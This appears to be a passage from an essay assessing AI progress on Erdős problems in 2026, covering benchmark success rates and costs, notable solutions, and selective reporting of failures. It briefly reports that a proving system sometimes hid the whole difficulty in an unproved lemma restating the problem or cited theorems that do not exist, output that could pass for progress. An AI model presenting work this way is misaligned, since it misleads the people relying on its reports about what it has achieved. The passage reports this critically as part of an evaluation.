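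Those nine statements come from only seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of them (#26, #125, #152 and #846) as unambiguously resolved. Whether #741 is resolved depends on what "density" means, and the remaining two are still open because the system solved only parts or variants of them.

#125 went through a correction much like that of #728. It concerns the sums one can make by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for one meaning of "density". The statement was then changed to "lower density", and the system solved the corrected version as well.

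Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined some of the failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Other times it cited theorems that did not exist. Lean rejects such proofs, but they could look like progress if written in prose.

The team later tested a simpler system on the nine solved statements. It solved them all, though at greater cost on the harder ones, so the more elaborate design was not essential for those nine. The test does not measure the simpler system's success rate on the full set, because the team chose statements that its best system had already solved.

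FrontierMath Erdős avoids several of these difficulties because Bloom chose the problems before the test. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126. It also disproved #1, but this did not count because the attempt cost $405. The average cost per solution, including failed attempts, is about $10,000.

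Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt, and the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. It solved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck. Rerunning GPT-5.2 Pro on the clarified version of #728 would show whether it could solve that problem reliably or had been lucky.

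All four success rates are low, but the problems were not equally hard. Many of the problems in the first two projects were obscure, while the 68 conjectures are among the most difficult on Bloom's list. A 3% success rate on those conjectures is a far greater achievement than 2% on the whole list. Easy problems also tend to be solved first, so a later system that is no better than an earlier one will do worse on the remaining problems.

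According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or a quarter, by 29 October 2026. All 68 had been open in August. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October accounts for many of the 17. The running total covers everyone's efforts, with no common budget, so it isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%.

### Later solutions with new ideas

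In January it was fair to say that AI solved Erdős problems by reusing known techniques. The solution of #1196 was an early exception. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement and no other information, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Nature reported that the solution's strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in other AI-generated solutions.

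The model needed no second message about a missing case, so #1196 is also a clearer example of autonomy than #728. The idea was useful beyond the original question, and the resulting paper also covers #164 and #1217. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that formalised that paper's main theorems. The researchers also gave the paper to Aristotle, which failed after tens of hours. Aristotle had needed no more than about a day for the full proof of #728, which gives some idea of how much shorter and simpler that proof was.

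OpenAI's May 2026 counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture was a bigger change. Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs of points one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians believed him. The counterexample used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques soon helped to solve other problems.

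Gowers wrote in November 2025 that language models were not yet likely to find the main idea for a difficult problem. Six months later, he wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close, which puts the #728 proof well below the unit distance paper.

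OpenAI also called its result the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. This does not conflict with Tao's statement, because #728 was neither prominent nor central. January is a reasonable date for when AI began to solve open Erdős problems, and May for when it began to solve important ones.

### Later solutions to harder problems

The second January caution, that AI solved problems nobody had seriously tried, fits #728 well. Feng and colleagues similarly attributed their own results to the problems being obscure rather than difficult.

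A lack of attention from experts cannot explain why #119, which AI solved in July, was still open. The problem concerns points chosen one after another on a circle of radius 1. Let M_n be the largest possible product of the distances from a point on the circle to the first n chosen points. If those n points are evenly spaced, M_n is only 2, but a single sequence cannot keep its points evenly spaced at every stage. Erdős asked how large M_n must become. Wagner proved in 1980 that it exceeds a fixed power of log n infinitely often, and Beck improved this to a power of n in 1991, as Google DeepMind notes in its entry for the problem. Beck's result, published in the *Annals*, left open whether the sum of the M_n must also grow faster than n by a fixed power.

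The same is true of #1, which GPT-6 Astra disproved in August. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, but other sets can have a slightly smaller maximum. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 7 work, and their maximum is smaller than that of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the maximum could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction. Its two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384.

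Experts had also tried for decades to settle the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which is not one of Erdős's problems. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

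A trade-off between autonomy and difficulty may still exist, but at a much higher level than in January. The unit distance counterexample had already shown that AI working alone could go beyond short proofs that use standard techniques.

Tao's estimate that AI could solve 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal help is also outdated. It was for the tools available in January, and the similar rate in the database suggests it was about right for them. His view that moderately difficult problems might remain out of reach was outdated within a few months.

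### Failures that still go unreported

The caution about selective reporting still applies. OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, each of which cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as acknowledging that it had tried other major problems without success, but Brown gave no number. OpenAI found the unit distance counterexample while testing its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", so that success also came from a larger set of attempts.

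Unreported failures weaken some claims less than others. Many mathematicians had tried the unit distance problem, so the counterexample is impressive even if the model failed on every other problem in the collection. #728 has no such history. Its solution showed that AI could sometimes settle an open problem within reach of known methods, but only projects that also counted their failures could begin to estimate how often.
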